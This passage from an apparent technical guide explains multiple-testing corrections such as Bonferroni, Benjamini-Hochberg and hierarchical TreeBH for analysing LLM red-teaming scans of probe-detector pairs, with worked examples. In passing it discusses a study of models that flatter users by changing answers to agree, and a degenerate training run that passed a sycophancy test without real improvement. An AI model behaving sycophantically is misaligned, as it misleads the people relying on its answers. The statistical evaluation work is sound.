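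The usual proof also assumes subset pivotality, meaning that the p-values of harmless pairs behave the same way whether or not other pairs have real failures. According to Meinshausen and colleagues, this holds when comparing two groups if each p-value depends only on the group labels and the data for its own test. A scan that estimates one within-prompt correlation for all pairs could violate this assumption, because real failures would then affect the p-values of harmless pairs. Romano and Wolf, in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, developed a version that does not need the assumption.

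Related prompts cause more trouble in practice. Prompts built from one template should move together when the test rearranges the data, so a probe with only four templates has 16 possible arrangements, too few for any result to pass. In *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures*, a simulation for gene studies, permutation methods had no power with three samples per group.

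The bootstrap version, like garak's intervals, works worst when hits are rare. Arawjo (2026) tested such corrections on data from language-model evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, and recommends avoiding Romano and Wolf's method if any group has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome. In the example scan, 44% of the harmless pairs would have fewer than five hits. Holm's method is therefore safer for tests against a low benchmark rate, and Westfall-Young is better suited to comparing versions.

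The gain in power from Westfall-Young varies a lot. In simulations by Meinshausen and colleagues, it detected 20% to 250% more real effects than Holm's method, with the largest gains when there were many highly correlated tests. Arawjo compared three to five models on real pass-or-fail benchmarks and found a much smaller gain. The probability of showing that the best model differed from all the others was 12.0% with Bonferroni, 13.4% with Holm and 14.4% with Westfall-Young. The family-wise error rates, in the same order, were 2.0%, 2.0% and 3.8%. A scan has far more tests than those comparisons, so it could gain more if its detectors overlap heavily.

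### When the guarantee is worth having

Limiting the chance of any false discovery makes sense when a single one would do serious damage, for example when one finding would block a release or when a researcher plans to publish one vulnerability as a headline result. Because these decisions depend on one finding rather than a long list, the argument that a few errors are acceptable does not apply.

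Limiting the chance of any false alarm makes little sense for a first sweep whose findings someone will check anyway. The example scan would miss 12 more real failures and avoid about eight false alarms, most of which a retest would have removed.

The analyst can also combine the two approaches by first reporting every pair with at least 10 hits, then collecting 200 new responses for each of the 36 findings and applying Bonferroni to the new data alone. With 36 tests instead of 300, the cut-off is 21 hits in 200. This finds 27.6 of the 30 real failures on average and keeps the family-wise error rate below 5%. It requires 7,200 additional responses, compared with 30,000 for doubling the whole scan.

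### The objection that misses cost more

Many security engineers would say that these corrections guard against the wrong mistake, because a missed vulnerability does more harm than a false alarm. Holm gives the traditional reason for guarding against false discoveries: researchers make a claim only when they reject a null hypothesis. Hemerik adds that a miss is "in a sense not an error at all". This reasoning suits a scientific journal better than a safety scan, where readers may take a missing entry to mean that the model is safe and act on that belief.

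The reply is that nothing requires a limit of 5%. The operator can choose a level that reflects the costs, which in the example scan means choosing a row of this table:

| Hits needed in 100 | Average false discoveries | Chance of at least one | Real failures missed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | over 99.9% | 1.7 |
| 11 | 3.1 | 96% | 3.0 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 69% | 4.9 |
| 13 | 0.4 | 33% | 7.4 |
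| 14 | 0.13 | 12% | 10.4 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 4% | 13.7 |

If a missed failure is as bad as ten false alarms, the best cut-off is 10 hits. A cut-off of 15 hits is better than 14 only if a false alarm is at least 37 times as bad as a missed failure. With three real failures instead of 30, a false alarm would need to be only about 3.4 times as bad, because a stricter cut-off would then miss fewer real failures. The best cut-off therefore depends on how many failures the operator expects as well as on how bad each kind of mistake is.

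The operator can also divide the 5% unequally, because Bonferroni's proof requires only that the shares add up to 5%. For example, if 10 pairs concern the most dangerous behaviour and together receive half of the 5%, their cut-off falls to 13 hits and the cut-off for the other 290 pairs rises to 16. The operator has to assign the shares before the scan, because someone who has seen the results could choose shares that turn particular pairs into findings.

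The reply works less well for very lenient cut-offs. In the first row, at least one false discovery is almost certain, so the family-wise error rate no longer helps in choosing a level. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* proposes limiting the chance of *k* or more false discoveries when the ordinary limit is too strict. The p-value limit becomes *k* × α/*m*. Keeping the chance of three or more false discoveries at 5% would lower the cut-off to 14 hits, and doing the same for ten or more would lower it to 13. But this still limits the number of errors rather than their share of the list, and three false entries matter much more in a list of four than in a list of 40.

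## Benjamini-Hochberg: limiting the share of findings that are false

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the average share of findings that are false instead of the chance of any false finding. In one of their examples, drug developers screen many chemicals and then retest the promising ones. A few false leads do little harm, but too many would burden the second round of tests. The first sweep of a safety scan has the same purpose if someone will retest or read the findings.

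### The procedure on ten p-values

1. Choose the highest acceptable false discovery rate, *q*. Here it is 10%.
2. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the p-value at rank *i* the limit *i* × *q*/*m*.
4. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
5. Report the pair at that rank and every pair ranked before it.

| Rank | P-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
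|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | No |

The highest rank that meets its limit is 4, so the analyst reports four findings. They include the pair at rank 3, even though its p-value is above its own limit. With a family-wise error rate of 10%, the analyst would report only the first two using either Bonferroni or Holm.

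Rank 3 is included because the procedure always picks the longest list whose estimated false share is at most *q*, as Benjamini and Hochberg showed. The estimate assumes that all ten pairs are harmless. A cut-off of 0.037 would then produce 10 × 0.037, or 0.37, false findings on average. The list at that cut-off has four entries, so its estimated false share is 0.37/4, or 9%. Stopping at rank 3 would give 0.34/3, or 11%, and going on to rank 5 would give 0.61/5, or 12%.

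Benjamini and Hochberg tried their procedure on a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. At the 5% level, the Bonferroni correction found three of 15 comparisons significant. Their procedure added a fourth, a lower death rate in hospital. Its p-value, the fourth smallest, was 0.0095, below the limit of 4 × 0.05/15, or about 0.013.

### The example scan at a 10% rate

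The same estimate gives the cut-off for the example scan of 300 pairs:

| Hits needed in 100 | Average number of findings | False findings expected if all 300 pairs were harmless | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 8.5 | 24% |
| 11 | 30 | 3.4 | 11% |
| 12 | 26 | 1.3 | 5% |
| 13 | 23 | 0.4 | 2% |

Twelve hits is the most lenient cut-off at which the estimated share of false findings is 10% or less. The number of findings varies from scan to scan, but the procedure gives a cut-off of 12 hits in about 96% of scans and 11 in nearly all the rest. With a cut-off of 12, the list has about 26 findings, about one of them false. It includes 25 of the 30 real failures, compared with 16 under Bonferroni and 28 without correction.

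The average false share is about 5%, half what the analyst allowed. One reason is that the estimate treats all 300 pairs as harmless when only 270 are. The other is that hits come in whole numbers, so the p-value moves in jumps. At rank 26 the limit is 0.0087, but 11 hits give a p-value of 0.0115 and 12 hits give 0.0043.

### What the guarantee covers

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, the false discovery rate is at most *q* × *m*₀/*m*, where *m*₀ of the *m* pairs are harmless. This bound is 9% in the example scan.

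A later proof bounds each harmless pair's contribution to the false share separately. Suppose the list will have *k* entries if it includes a given harmless pair. The pair is listed only if its p-value is at most *k* × *q*/*m*, which has probability at most *k* × *q*/*m*. If listed, it makes up 1/*k* of the list. Its average contribution to the false share is therefore at most *q*/*m*, whatever *k* is, and the *m*₀ harmless pairs together contribute at most *q* × *m*₀/*m*.

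The limit applies only to the average, because no procedure could keep the false share below 10% in every report. If a model has no real failures, even one finding makes the false share 100%, and the procedure can only make such reports rare. Between 4% and 5% of the example scans of such a model would list something. In 2002, John Storey proposed a stricter measure, the positive false discovery rate, which averages the false share only over scans that report at least one finding and is therefore 100% for a model with no real failures.

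The guarantee also does not show which findings are true, or that each one has a 90% chance of being true. Borderline findings are the least reliable. In the example scan, 23% of the findings with exactly 12 hits are false.

### When correlated tests keep the guarantee

The proof assumes that the other pairs, which determine *k*, carry no information about the harmless pair's p-value. Real scans violate this assumption because their pairs share responses, prompts and templates. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the same limit holds under a weaker condition, positive regression dependence. It requires that for every harmless pair *i*,

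P(*X* ∈ *D* | *X*ᵢ = *x*) does not decrease as *x* increases.

Here *X* is the set of results for all pairs, such as their hit counts, and *X*ᵢ is the result for pair *i*. *D* can be any condition that stays true when results get worse, such as "at least 20 pairs have 12 or more hits". In words, extra hits on a harmless pair must never make bad results elsewhere less likely. The real failures can depend on each other in any way.

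For one-sided tests with normally distributed results, the condition holds if no harmless test is negatively correlated with any other test. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) notes that the condition is much harder to verify for two-sided tests. These look for a change in either direction, so both unusually high and unusually low results give small p-values. Most questions in a safety scan are one-sided, since the analyst wants to know whether the model fails too often or got worse.

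The analyst has to judge from how the tests were built whether the condition holds, because checking it from the scan's results would require knowing which pairs are harmless.

The condition is plausible when two detectors look for the same behaviour in the same responses, because an unlucky sample with many bad answers adds hits to both. In the extreme case, the detectors always agree. The notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* give an example where all the tests are harmless and identical, so either all of them are false findings or none are. Even then, the false discovery rate is exactly *q*.

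Comparing several new model versions with one shared baseline also tends to create positive dependence. If the old version gave unusually few bad answers in its scan by chance, every new version looks worse. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the condition holds for the medical equivalent, in which several treatments are compared with a single control group using one-sided tests, assuming normally distributed measurements. In their example, researchers compared six groups of mice with one control group. The procedure found four differences at a 5% false discovery rate, while a resampling method that limits the family-wise error rate found three.

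Tests also become dependent when they share one reference sample. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) test which documents a model saw in training by comparing each document's score with scores from one collection of documents known to be absent. They proved that Benjamini-Hochberg still limits the false discovery rate, provided that the reference documents are statistically interchangeable with the target documents the model did not see in training. Similarly, a scan that takes its benchmark rates from one set of harmless responses needs that set to resemble the harmless responses in the scan, and its p-values must allow for the set's limited size.

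### Detectors that flag opposite things

Some scans test for both harmful compliance and excessive refusal. If one detector flags compliance and another flags refusal in the same responses, a response flagged by one can't be flagged by the other, so the condition fails. Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022), in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, list assigning exactly one label to each item as a standard example of negative dependence. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can exceed its target in such cases, but they proved that the excess is limited by a factor that does not grow with the number of tests.

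The worst pattern is a negative correlation between harmless pairs and real failures. Suppose the refusal pairs are harmless and the compliance pairs are real failures. If the model happens to refuse more often than usual during the scan, the refusal pairs produce false findings and some compliance pairs drop off the list, both of which raise the share of findings that are false.

*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved a conjecture that the procedure always keeps the false discovery rate within its target for two-sided tests with normally distributed results. The proof, found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro, uses a large family of tests in which 96% are harmless and the real effects move in the opposite direction to the harmless ones. With a target of 1%, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04%. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg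 Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) then constructed worse cases, in which a target of 10% can produce a rate of at least 12% for two-sided tests and 15% for one-sided tests.

Both designed their examples to maximise the problem. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which 199 harmless tests have a correlation of −0.3 with a single real effect. With one-sided tests, the false discovery rate is 4.9% at a target of 5% and 0.505% at a target of 0.5%. Detector errors and clustered responses are therefore a bigger concern for an analyst who mixes opposing detectors. Either can raise a 10% rate to 50% or more, while mixing the detectors might raise it to 15%. Putting the refusal tests into a separate family avoids most of the increase from mixing.

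### A correction for any kind of dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that needs no assumption about dependence. The analyst divides *q* by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m* and then follows the usual steps.

The sum comes from the worst case. A p-value between the limits for ranks *j* − 1 and *j* can be on the list only if the list has at least *j* entries, so it adds at most 1/*j* to the false share. A harmless pair's p-value falls in that interval with probability *q*/*m*. Over all ranks, each harmless pair therefore adds at most *q*/*m* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) to the expected false share, and dividing *q* by the sum in parentheses brings this limit back to *q*/*m*.

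For 300 tests, the sum is 6.28, so a 10% rate requires running the procedure at 1.6%. The cut-off in the example scan rises to 14 hits, and the list shrinks to about 20 findings:

| Method | Usual cut-off | Real failures found, out of 30 | Average false findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, p ≤ 0.05 | 10 hits | 28.3 | 7.6 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | 12 hits | 25.1 | 1.2 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 10% | 14 hits | 19.6 | 0.13 |
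| Bonferroni, 5% | 15 hits | 16.3 | 0.04 |

The stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, loses more than five real failures to remove about one false finding. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a similar loss of power in a simulated school trial with 20 outcomes, three of which had really improved. At a 5% false discovery rate, Benjamini-Hochberg found 1.5 of the three on average and Benjamini-Yekutieli found 1.0. Chi and colleagues report that they have rarely seen the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction used in practice because it reduces power so much.

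Without the correction, the false discovery rate in the example scan is guaranteed only to be at most 6.28 × 9%, or 57%, under arbitrary dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the joint distribution that reaches this kind of limit "quite bizarre". For normally distributed results, Wei proved a limit that does not depend on the number of tests. With one-sided tests it is *u*(1 + ln(1/*u*)), where *u* = 2e × *q* × *m*₀/*m* and e is about 2.718. This limit is 84% here, which is even less useful than 57%, but it means that a low enough *q* can keep the false discovery rate below any chosen level, however many such tests are run.

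Plain Benjamini-Hochberg is the more sensible default for a scan with one-sided tests whose detectors all flag harmful behaviour. Benjamini-Yekutieli is worth the loss of power if some tests are negatively correlated and nobody can retest the findings. Like Benjamini-Yekutieli, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg based on e-values allows any dependence between tests, and scans that choose their own tests can use it.

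### A good average with a bad report

Positive correlation preserves the average but makes single reports less predictable. Suppose again that the 270 harmless pairs in the example scan fall into 27 groups of 10 that always give the same result, while the 30 real failures remain independent. At a 10% rate, repeated scans would look like this:

| Share of scans | False findings | False share of the list |
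|---|---|---|
| 74% | None | 0% |
| 22% | 10 | About 27% |
| 4% | 20 or more | 43% or more |

The average share of false findings per report is 7.6%, so the procedure works as intended. But a quarter of the reports contain at least ten false findings, and readers have no direct way to tell whether theirs is one of them.

The procedure's flexible cut-off makes these batches more common. A group of ten harmless pairs with 11 hits each usually brings the number of pairs with at least 11 hits to 35 or more, which is enough to lower the cut-off from 12 to 11. All ten then enter the list, whereas a fixed cut-off of 12 would have kept them out.

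Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, expresses the false share in a single report as

*q* × (*m*₀/*m*) × (share of harmless pairs at or below the cut-off) / (cut-off).

The cut-off here is the procedure's limit for the last finding on the list. In a scan with one bad group, the list has about 37 findings, so the limit is 37 × 0.1/300, or 1.2%. The 10 false findings are 3.7% of the harmless pairs, three times the expected 1.2%. The false share is therefore also three times its expected value of 9%, or 27%.

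In most settings, this ratio averages close to 1 because false findings and total findings tend to rise together. Sun simulated 10,000 two-sided tests, 90% of them harmless, with a target false share of 10%. Without correlation, the false share averaged 9%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A typical correlation of only 0.1 between tests left the average at 9% but raised the standard deviation to about five points. Correlations too weak to notice in a scan can therefore make the false share in one report twice the average. Sun's theory covers weak correlation and scans with many findings, so it does not extend to a scan with two or three findings.

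If ten of 37 findings come from one template, new prompts for that template will show whether the whole group is real.

### When p-values can take only a few values

The guarantee still holds when p-values come from counts. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that for independent tests, such p-values can only lower the false discovery rate. But they also reduce power, severely when samples are small.

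With 20 responses per pair and a benchmark hit rate of 5%, four hits give a p-value of 0.016, five give 0.0026 and six give 0.00033. In a scan of 300 pairs with a false discovery rate of 10%, a pair with six hits counts as a finding even if no other pair does. Pairs with five hits count only if at least eight pairs have five or more, and pairs with four hits only if at least 48 pairs have four or more. If 30 pairs have a true hit rate of 15%, the scan finds about three of them, compared with 25 when each pair has 100 responses.

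Very small samples can make any finding impossible. *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (2026) applied the procedure to 15 tests at the 10% level, with only three to five cases per test. The smallest p-value was 0.375, and no test survived. None could have survived, whatever the results. Even a unanimous result in five cases gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, and only three tests had that many cases, so the limit they had to meet was at most the 0.02 allowed at rank 3. An empty list from such a study gives no information about whether the effects exist, and the same is true of a scan with too few responses.

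### When p-values are themselves estimates

Some p-values come from simulation. The analyst simulates *B* results under the null hypothesis and counts the number, *k*, that are at least as extreme as the observed result. The usual estimate of the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, studied the effect of a small *B*. They took ten anomaly detection datasets, marked some points as real effects, simulated p-values and estimated them from a limited number of draws. The false discovery rate under Benjamini-Hochberg substantially exceeded the 10% target. But they had also flipped 20% of the labels at random to imitate errors in the data, so the experiment does not show how much of the excess came from the small *B* and how much from the flipped labels. The flipped labels may explain much of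 it, because if the draws are independent and the analyst uses the formula with the added ones, a harmless test has at most a 5% chance of an estimated p-value of 5% or less, however few the draws.

Estimating the p-value as *k*/*B*, without adding one to both *k* and *B*, breaks the guarantee more directly. The estimate is zero whenever no draw is as extreme as the observed result, and a p-value of zero passes every limit. With 99 draws per pair, this happens to 1% of harmless pairs, so the example scan would gain an average of 2.7 false findings that no correction could remove.

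A scan that uses the right formula but too few draws cannot produce any findings. In another experiment, Perets and Mannor looked for prompts on which six language models consistently differed from a baseline model. With six draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, or 0.143, so Benjamini-Hochberg cannot select any of the 805 prompts at a 10% rate. To detect one isolated finding among 300 pairs, a scan needs a p-value of 0.00033, which requires at least 2,999 draws. Garak's default of 10,000 resamples for its intervals would be enough, as long as the analyst resamples from data that represent the null hypothesis.

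### Estimating the share of harmless pairs

The procedure treats every pair as harmless, which is wasteful if many failures are real. Storey's estimator uses the large p-values to correct this. Real failures rarely produce large p-values, so nearly all of those above some value λ come from harmless pairs, and a share of 1 − λ of harmless pairs should be there. The estimated share of harmless pairs is

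(number of p-values above λ) / (*m* × (1 − λ)).

The analyst then runs Benjamini-Hochberg with *q* divided by this estimate.

In the example scan, a pair with five hits has a p-value of 0.564. With λ = 0.564, about 118 pairs have larger p-values, and the estimate is 118/(300 × 0.436), or 90%, which is correct. The procedure can therefore run at 11.1% instead of 10%. In roughly two scans out of five, this lowers the cut-off to 11 hits, which adds about two real failures to the findings.

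The common choice of λ = 0.5 would give 111%, because no pair can have a p-value between 0.384 and 0.564. For count data, λ should be a value that the p-value can take.

The gain is larger for a model with many failures, but in real scans most harmless pairs probably fail less often than the benchmark allows, so their p-values pile up near 1. If their true rate were 3% instead of 5%, the estimated share of harmless pairs would be about 170%. The analyst would have to cap it at 100% and would gain nothing. Correlated pairs also make the estimate unstable, because groups of p-values move above or below λ together.

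### Which tests belong in one family

The choice of family affects a false discovery rate correction differently from a Bonferroni correction. Each finding loosens the limits for the other tests, so doubtful results pass more easily when the family includes tests with obvious results.

Suppose the operator adds to the example scan 100 pairs on which the model fails every time, such as many encodings of one request that it always answers. At a 10% rate, the cut-off falls from 12 hits to 10. The list then has about 136 findings, of which 7.6, or 5.6%, are false. But all the false findings are among the 36 from the original 300 pairs, where they make up 21%. The added pairs lower the false share of the whole list, while the findings from the original pairs are the same as they would be without any correction.

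Adding tests that the model always passes has the opposite effect. With 700 extra pairs that never produce a hit, the cut-off rises to 13 hits, and the scan misses two or three more real failures. An operator could therefore make a doubtful finding appear or disappear by choosing which other tests to run, even if every added test is legitimate.

The choice between correcting within groups and correcting across all tests matters less when real effects are spread over all the tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a study of low-level lead exposure in children, with 35 outcomes in three groups. Critics had said the researchers should have corrected for all 35 at once. With a family-wise method at 5%, correcting within each group gave six findings, but correcting for all 35 gave two. With Benjamini-Hochberg, both approaches gave nine.

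In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained language models to stop changing their answers to agree with the user. They ran 166 one-sided tests for improvement across several experiments and applied Benjamini-Hochberg to all of them as one family, at a 5% false discovery rate. Of these, 77 passed. The largest passing p-value was 0.0228, just below the limit of 77 × 0.05/166, or 0.0232. They used a single family because the false discovery rate describes the whole set of comparisons in the paper. They also judged positive dependence between the tests plausible, since tests of the same training run share questions and a starting model.

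Treating the tests as one family is defensible for the claim that most of the 77 improvements are real, but it gives weaker support for any single experiment. A p-value of 0.02 passes here because dozens of other tests also passed. If it were the only small p-value in an experiment with ten tests, the limit would be 0.005 and it would fail. Conversely, a p-value of 0.04 fails here but would pass if its experiment were corrected separately and at least 80% of the tests in it passed. Mytsyk and colleagues print the uncorrected p-values in their appendices, so readers can redo the correction for a single experiment.

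For a scan, the family of tests should match the list of findings that someone will act on. If one team will work through all the findings, all 300 pairs belong in one family. If separate teams will handle malware and privacy, each category should be tested separately so that the false discovery rate holds for each team's list. Either way, the operator should leave out tests whose results everyone already knows.

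One of the 77 surviving results in the sycophancy study was statistically sound but useless. Mytsyk and colleagues measured how often a model changed its answer after the user stated an opinion. One training run had collapsed into giving the same answer to every question, so that model never changed its answer and passed the test for improvement. Its accuracy when the user stated an opinion fell by 25 percentage points. Benjamini-Hochberg correctly kept the result, because the rate of changed answers had fallen. The researchers recognised the problem only because they had also measured accuracy.

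## Hierarchical testing: attack categories first, single probes second

Engineers usually act on a scan by category. One team works on encoded text and another on role-play, and a summary for managers may say that the model is vulnerable to five kinds of attack. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the share of false findings among probe-detector pairs, but this doesn't guarantee that such a summary is right. Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hypotheses on a tree* that real effects often cluster in a few groups while false findings scatter, so each false finding can add a whole group that contains no real effect. Peterson (2016) showed that this happens in genetic studies, where researchers test pairs of gene variants and traits but report a list of variants.

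Hierarchical testing arranges the scan as a tree, with attack categories at the top, each category's probes below them, and each probe's detectors at the bottom. The null hypothesis for a category is that none of its probe-detector pairs has a real failure. The analyst tests the categories first, then looks for individual failures only in categories where the test rejects the null hypothesis.

### Testing a category as a whole

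Simes' test combines the p-values of a category into one. The analyst sorts the *k* p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the one at rank *j* by *k*/*j*, and takes the smallest result:

category p-value = minimum over *j* of (*p*₍ⱼ₎ × *k*/*j*).

Suppose six of a category's ten pairs have 11 hits in 100 responses, against a benchmark rate of 5%, and the other four look normal. Each of the six has a p-value of 0.0115, so Simes' test gives the category a p-value of 0.0115 × 10/6, or 0.019. If only one pair had 11 hits, the category's p-value would be 0.115. The test therefore gives a lower p-value when several pairs in a category are moderately bad than when only one is. A category's p-value is at or below *q* exactly when Benjamini-Hochberg, applied to its pairs at level *q*, would report at least one of them.

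Simes' test is valid if the pairs are independent or meet the positive dependence condition described for Benjamini-Hochberg. Two alternatives from *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, are valid under any dependence, so they suit categories that mix detectors of compliance and refusal. One is Bonferroni, which multiplies the smallest p-value by *k*. The other multiplies the Simes p-value by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, which is 2.93 for ten pairs. In the example with six bad pairs, Bonferroni gives 0.115 and the corrected Simes test gives 0.056. Bonferroni is better when only one or two pairs in a category of ten stand out.

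### A stricter level inside the selected categories

Applying an ordinary correction inside only the attack categories that look bad can let through too many false findings, because the correction doesn't account for choosing those categories by their small p-values. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, calculated what happens with 100 groups of ten tests when no effect is real. The analyst selects every group whose smallest p-value is below 0.05, which is 40% of them, and applies Bonferroni at 5% inside each. On average, 12% of the selected groups contain a false finding, instead of 5%. With groups of two tests, 51% of the selected groups contain one.

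Their remedy is to multiply the level by the share of groups selected. For a scan with 30 categories, it works as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each category with Simes' test.
2. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg at level *q* to the 30 category p-values, and call the number of selected categories *R*.
3. Inside each selected category, apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the pairs at level *R* × *q*/30.

If *q* is 10% and the analyst selects six of the 30 categories, the level inside each of the six is 2%. If the analyst selects all 30, the level stays at 10% because there was no selection to correct for.

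This limits the average of the false shares within the selected categories, but not the false share in any particular category. Benjamini and Bogomolov show that no procedure can limit the share in each selected category for every way of selecting. For example, if the analyst selects a harmless category because it contains a finding, all of its findings are false.

The analyst can also replace Benjamini-Hochberg in step 3 with Bonferroni at the same reduced level. If the categories are independent, this limits the average share of selected categories that contain any false finding, which suits categories where even one false alarm is a serious problem. This share can be much larger than the average false share within the selected categories. If three selected categories have false shares of 4%, 5% and 6%, the average is 5%, but all three contain a false finding.

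### Which error rate each method limits

The average false share per category can differ greatly from the false share of the whole list. In one example from Benjamini and Bogomolov, an analyst selects 40 groups. Thirty-six have one finding each, all true, and the other four have ten findings each, half of them false. The average false share per group is 5%, but 20 of the 76 findings, or 26%, are false. In their opposite example, 20 groups have one true and one false finding each, and another 20 groups have 18 true findings each. Only 5% of the 400 findings are false, but the average false share per group is 25%. As with the choice of family, the right measure depends on whether one team or several will handle the findings.

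An older method by Yekutieli (2008), in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate–Controlling Methodology*, applies Benjamini-Hochberg at the same level *q* at every step, without the reduction. Its guarantee covers the "outer nodes", the most specific findings the analyst reaches. According to *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018), the false discovery rate among these is at most 2 × *D* × *q* × δ, where *D* is the depth of the tree and δ is usually close to 1 and never above 1.44. With two levels and δ near 1, the analyst would have to set *q* to 2.5% to guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 10%.

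Yekutieli's guarantee also requires independent p-values. An ordinary scan does not meet this condition because it calculates each category's p-value from the p-values of the pairs in that category. Bogomolov and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is not reliable when every level uses the same data. Lynch and Guo (2016) developed hierarchical procedures for positive dependence and for dependence within blocks, and in some of their simulations these were more powerful than Yekutieli's method.

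TreeBH, by Bogomolov and colleagues, extends Benjamini and Bogomolov's rule to any number of levels. At each step down, the analyst multiplies *q* by the share of hypotheses selected at every level above. Suppose *q* is 10% and a scan selects six of 30 categories and, in one of them, two of five probes. The analyst then tests the detectors of those two probes at 6/30 × 2/5 × 10%, or 0.8%.

| Method | What it limits | Main condition |
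|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg on all pairs | The average false share of the listed pairs, but not of the categories they belong to | Independent or positively dependent tests |
| Benjamini and Bogomolov, with Benjamini-Hochberg at both steps | The average false share of the selected categories, and the average false share inside them | The same, with Simes' test for the categories |
| Yekutieli | The average false share of the most specific findings, at roughly 2 × *D* × *q* | Independent tests at all levels |
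| TreeBH | An average false share at every level, calculated by averaging upwards through the tree | Positive dependence at the lowest level, Simes' test and the same *q* throughout |

For TreeBH, the error of a selected probe is the share of its reported detectors that are false. The error of a selected category is the average over its selected probes, and the error of the scan is the average over its selected categories. A false finding therefore counts for more in a category with few findings than in one with many.

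### The example scan with two sets of categories

Suppose the 300 pairs of the example scan form 30 categories of ten. In the first arrangement, the 30 real failures sit in five categories with six each, and the other 25 categories are harmless. In the second, every category contains exactly one real failure. The scan's results are the same in both cases, so these could be two taxonomies applied to one model, for example by attack technique and by topic. With independent pairs and *q* at 10%, the two-step procedure gives these averages:

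| | Failures in five categories | One failure in each category |
|---|---|---|
| Categories selected | 5.4 (0.4 of them harmless) | 25.4 (none harmless) |
| Usual level inside them | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| Real failures found, out of 30 | 25.5 | 25.3 |
| False findings | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Real failures found by plain Benjamini-Hochberg | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| False findings from plain Benjamini-Hochberg | 1.2 | 1.2 |

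When the failures are concentrated, the hierarchical procedure finds as many of them as plain Benjamini-Hochberg and makes less than half as many false findings. It usually selects a harmless category only if the category has a pair with 13 hits, whereas plain Benjamini-Hochberg accepts any pair with 12. The gain is larger in the list of categories. Plain Benjamini-Hochberg adds about one harmless category to the five real ones, so on average about 16% of the categories it lists are false, compared with 6% for the hierarchical procedure and a target of 10%.

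When the failures are scattered, the procedure more than doubles the number of false findings. It selects nearly every category, so the testing level within each stays close to 10%. In a category where the real failure already has 12 or more hits, a second pair needs only 11, which harmless pairs reach more often. About 10% of the full list is false, compared with about 5% under plain Benjamini-Hochberg. The guarantee still holds because the false share averages only 6% across the selected categories. The list of categories is correct but useless, since it includes almost every category.

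The procedure also makes an isolated failure harder to find when the others are concentrated in a few categories. If the first arrangement had a 31st real failure, alone in a sixth category, that failure would usually need 13 hits instead of 12 to be detected, and the chance of finding it would fall from 84% to 75%.

These figures assume that the pairs are independent or positively dependent. The version of TreeBH for arbitrary dependence divides the level further, by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/300 for the pairs, and would find about 20 of the 30 concentrated failures. Bogomolov and colleagues believe that many applications do not need this version, based on their simulations and the robustness of Benjamini-Hochberg.

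They also compared TreeBH with plain Benjamini-Hochberg on real data about gut bacteria and bowel cancer, with 496 types of bacteria in 177 samples. At a 5% level, plain Benjamini-Hochberg reported 33 types and TreeBH reported 19. TreeBH still reported four species that the plain method did not, two of them from the group that the original study focused on. Nobody knows which findings are true, so the comparison can't show which list is more accurate.

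### Categories that were chosen too late

These guarantees assume that the categories do not depend on the results. Suppose the model has no real failures. Among 300 harmless pairs, the ten worst will typically be one with 12 hits, two with 11, five with 10 and two with 9. An analyst who notices that several of them involve role-play could put all ten into a new category called "persona attacks" and test it alone. Simes' test then gives a p-value of 0.035, and Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% inside the category reports all ten pairs. All ten findings are false, and plain Benjamini-Hochberg on the full scan would have reported none.

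This error is hard to notice because adversarial prompts usually fit several descriptions, so a faulty grouping can still have a plausible name. The safest protection is to assign probes to categories and save the assignments before the scan begins. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of how language models represent dangerous requests internally, did this by mapping the categories of its source benchmarks to eight types of harm before anyone inspected the models' outputs. An analyst who later finds a promising grouping can still use it, but should test it on new responses.

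### Categories that do not match the failures

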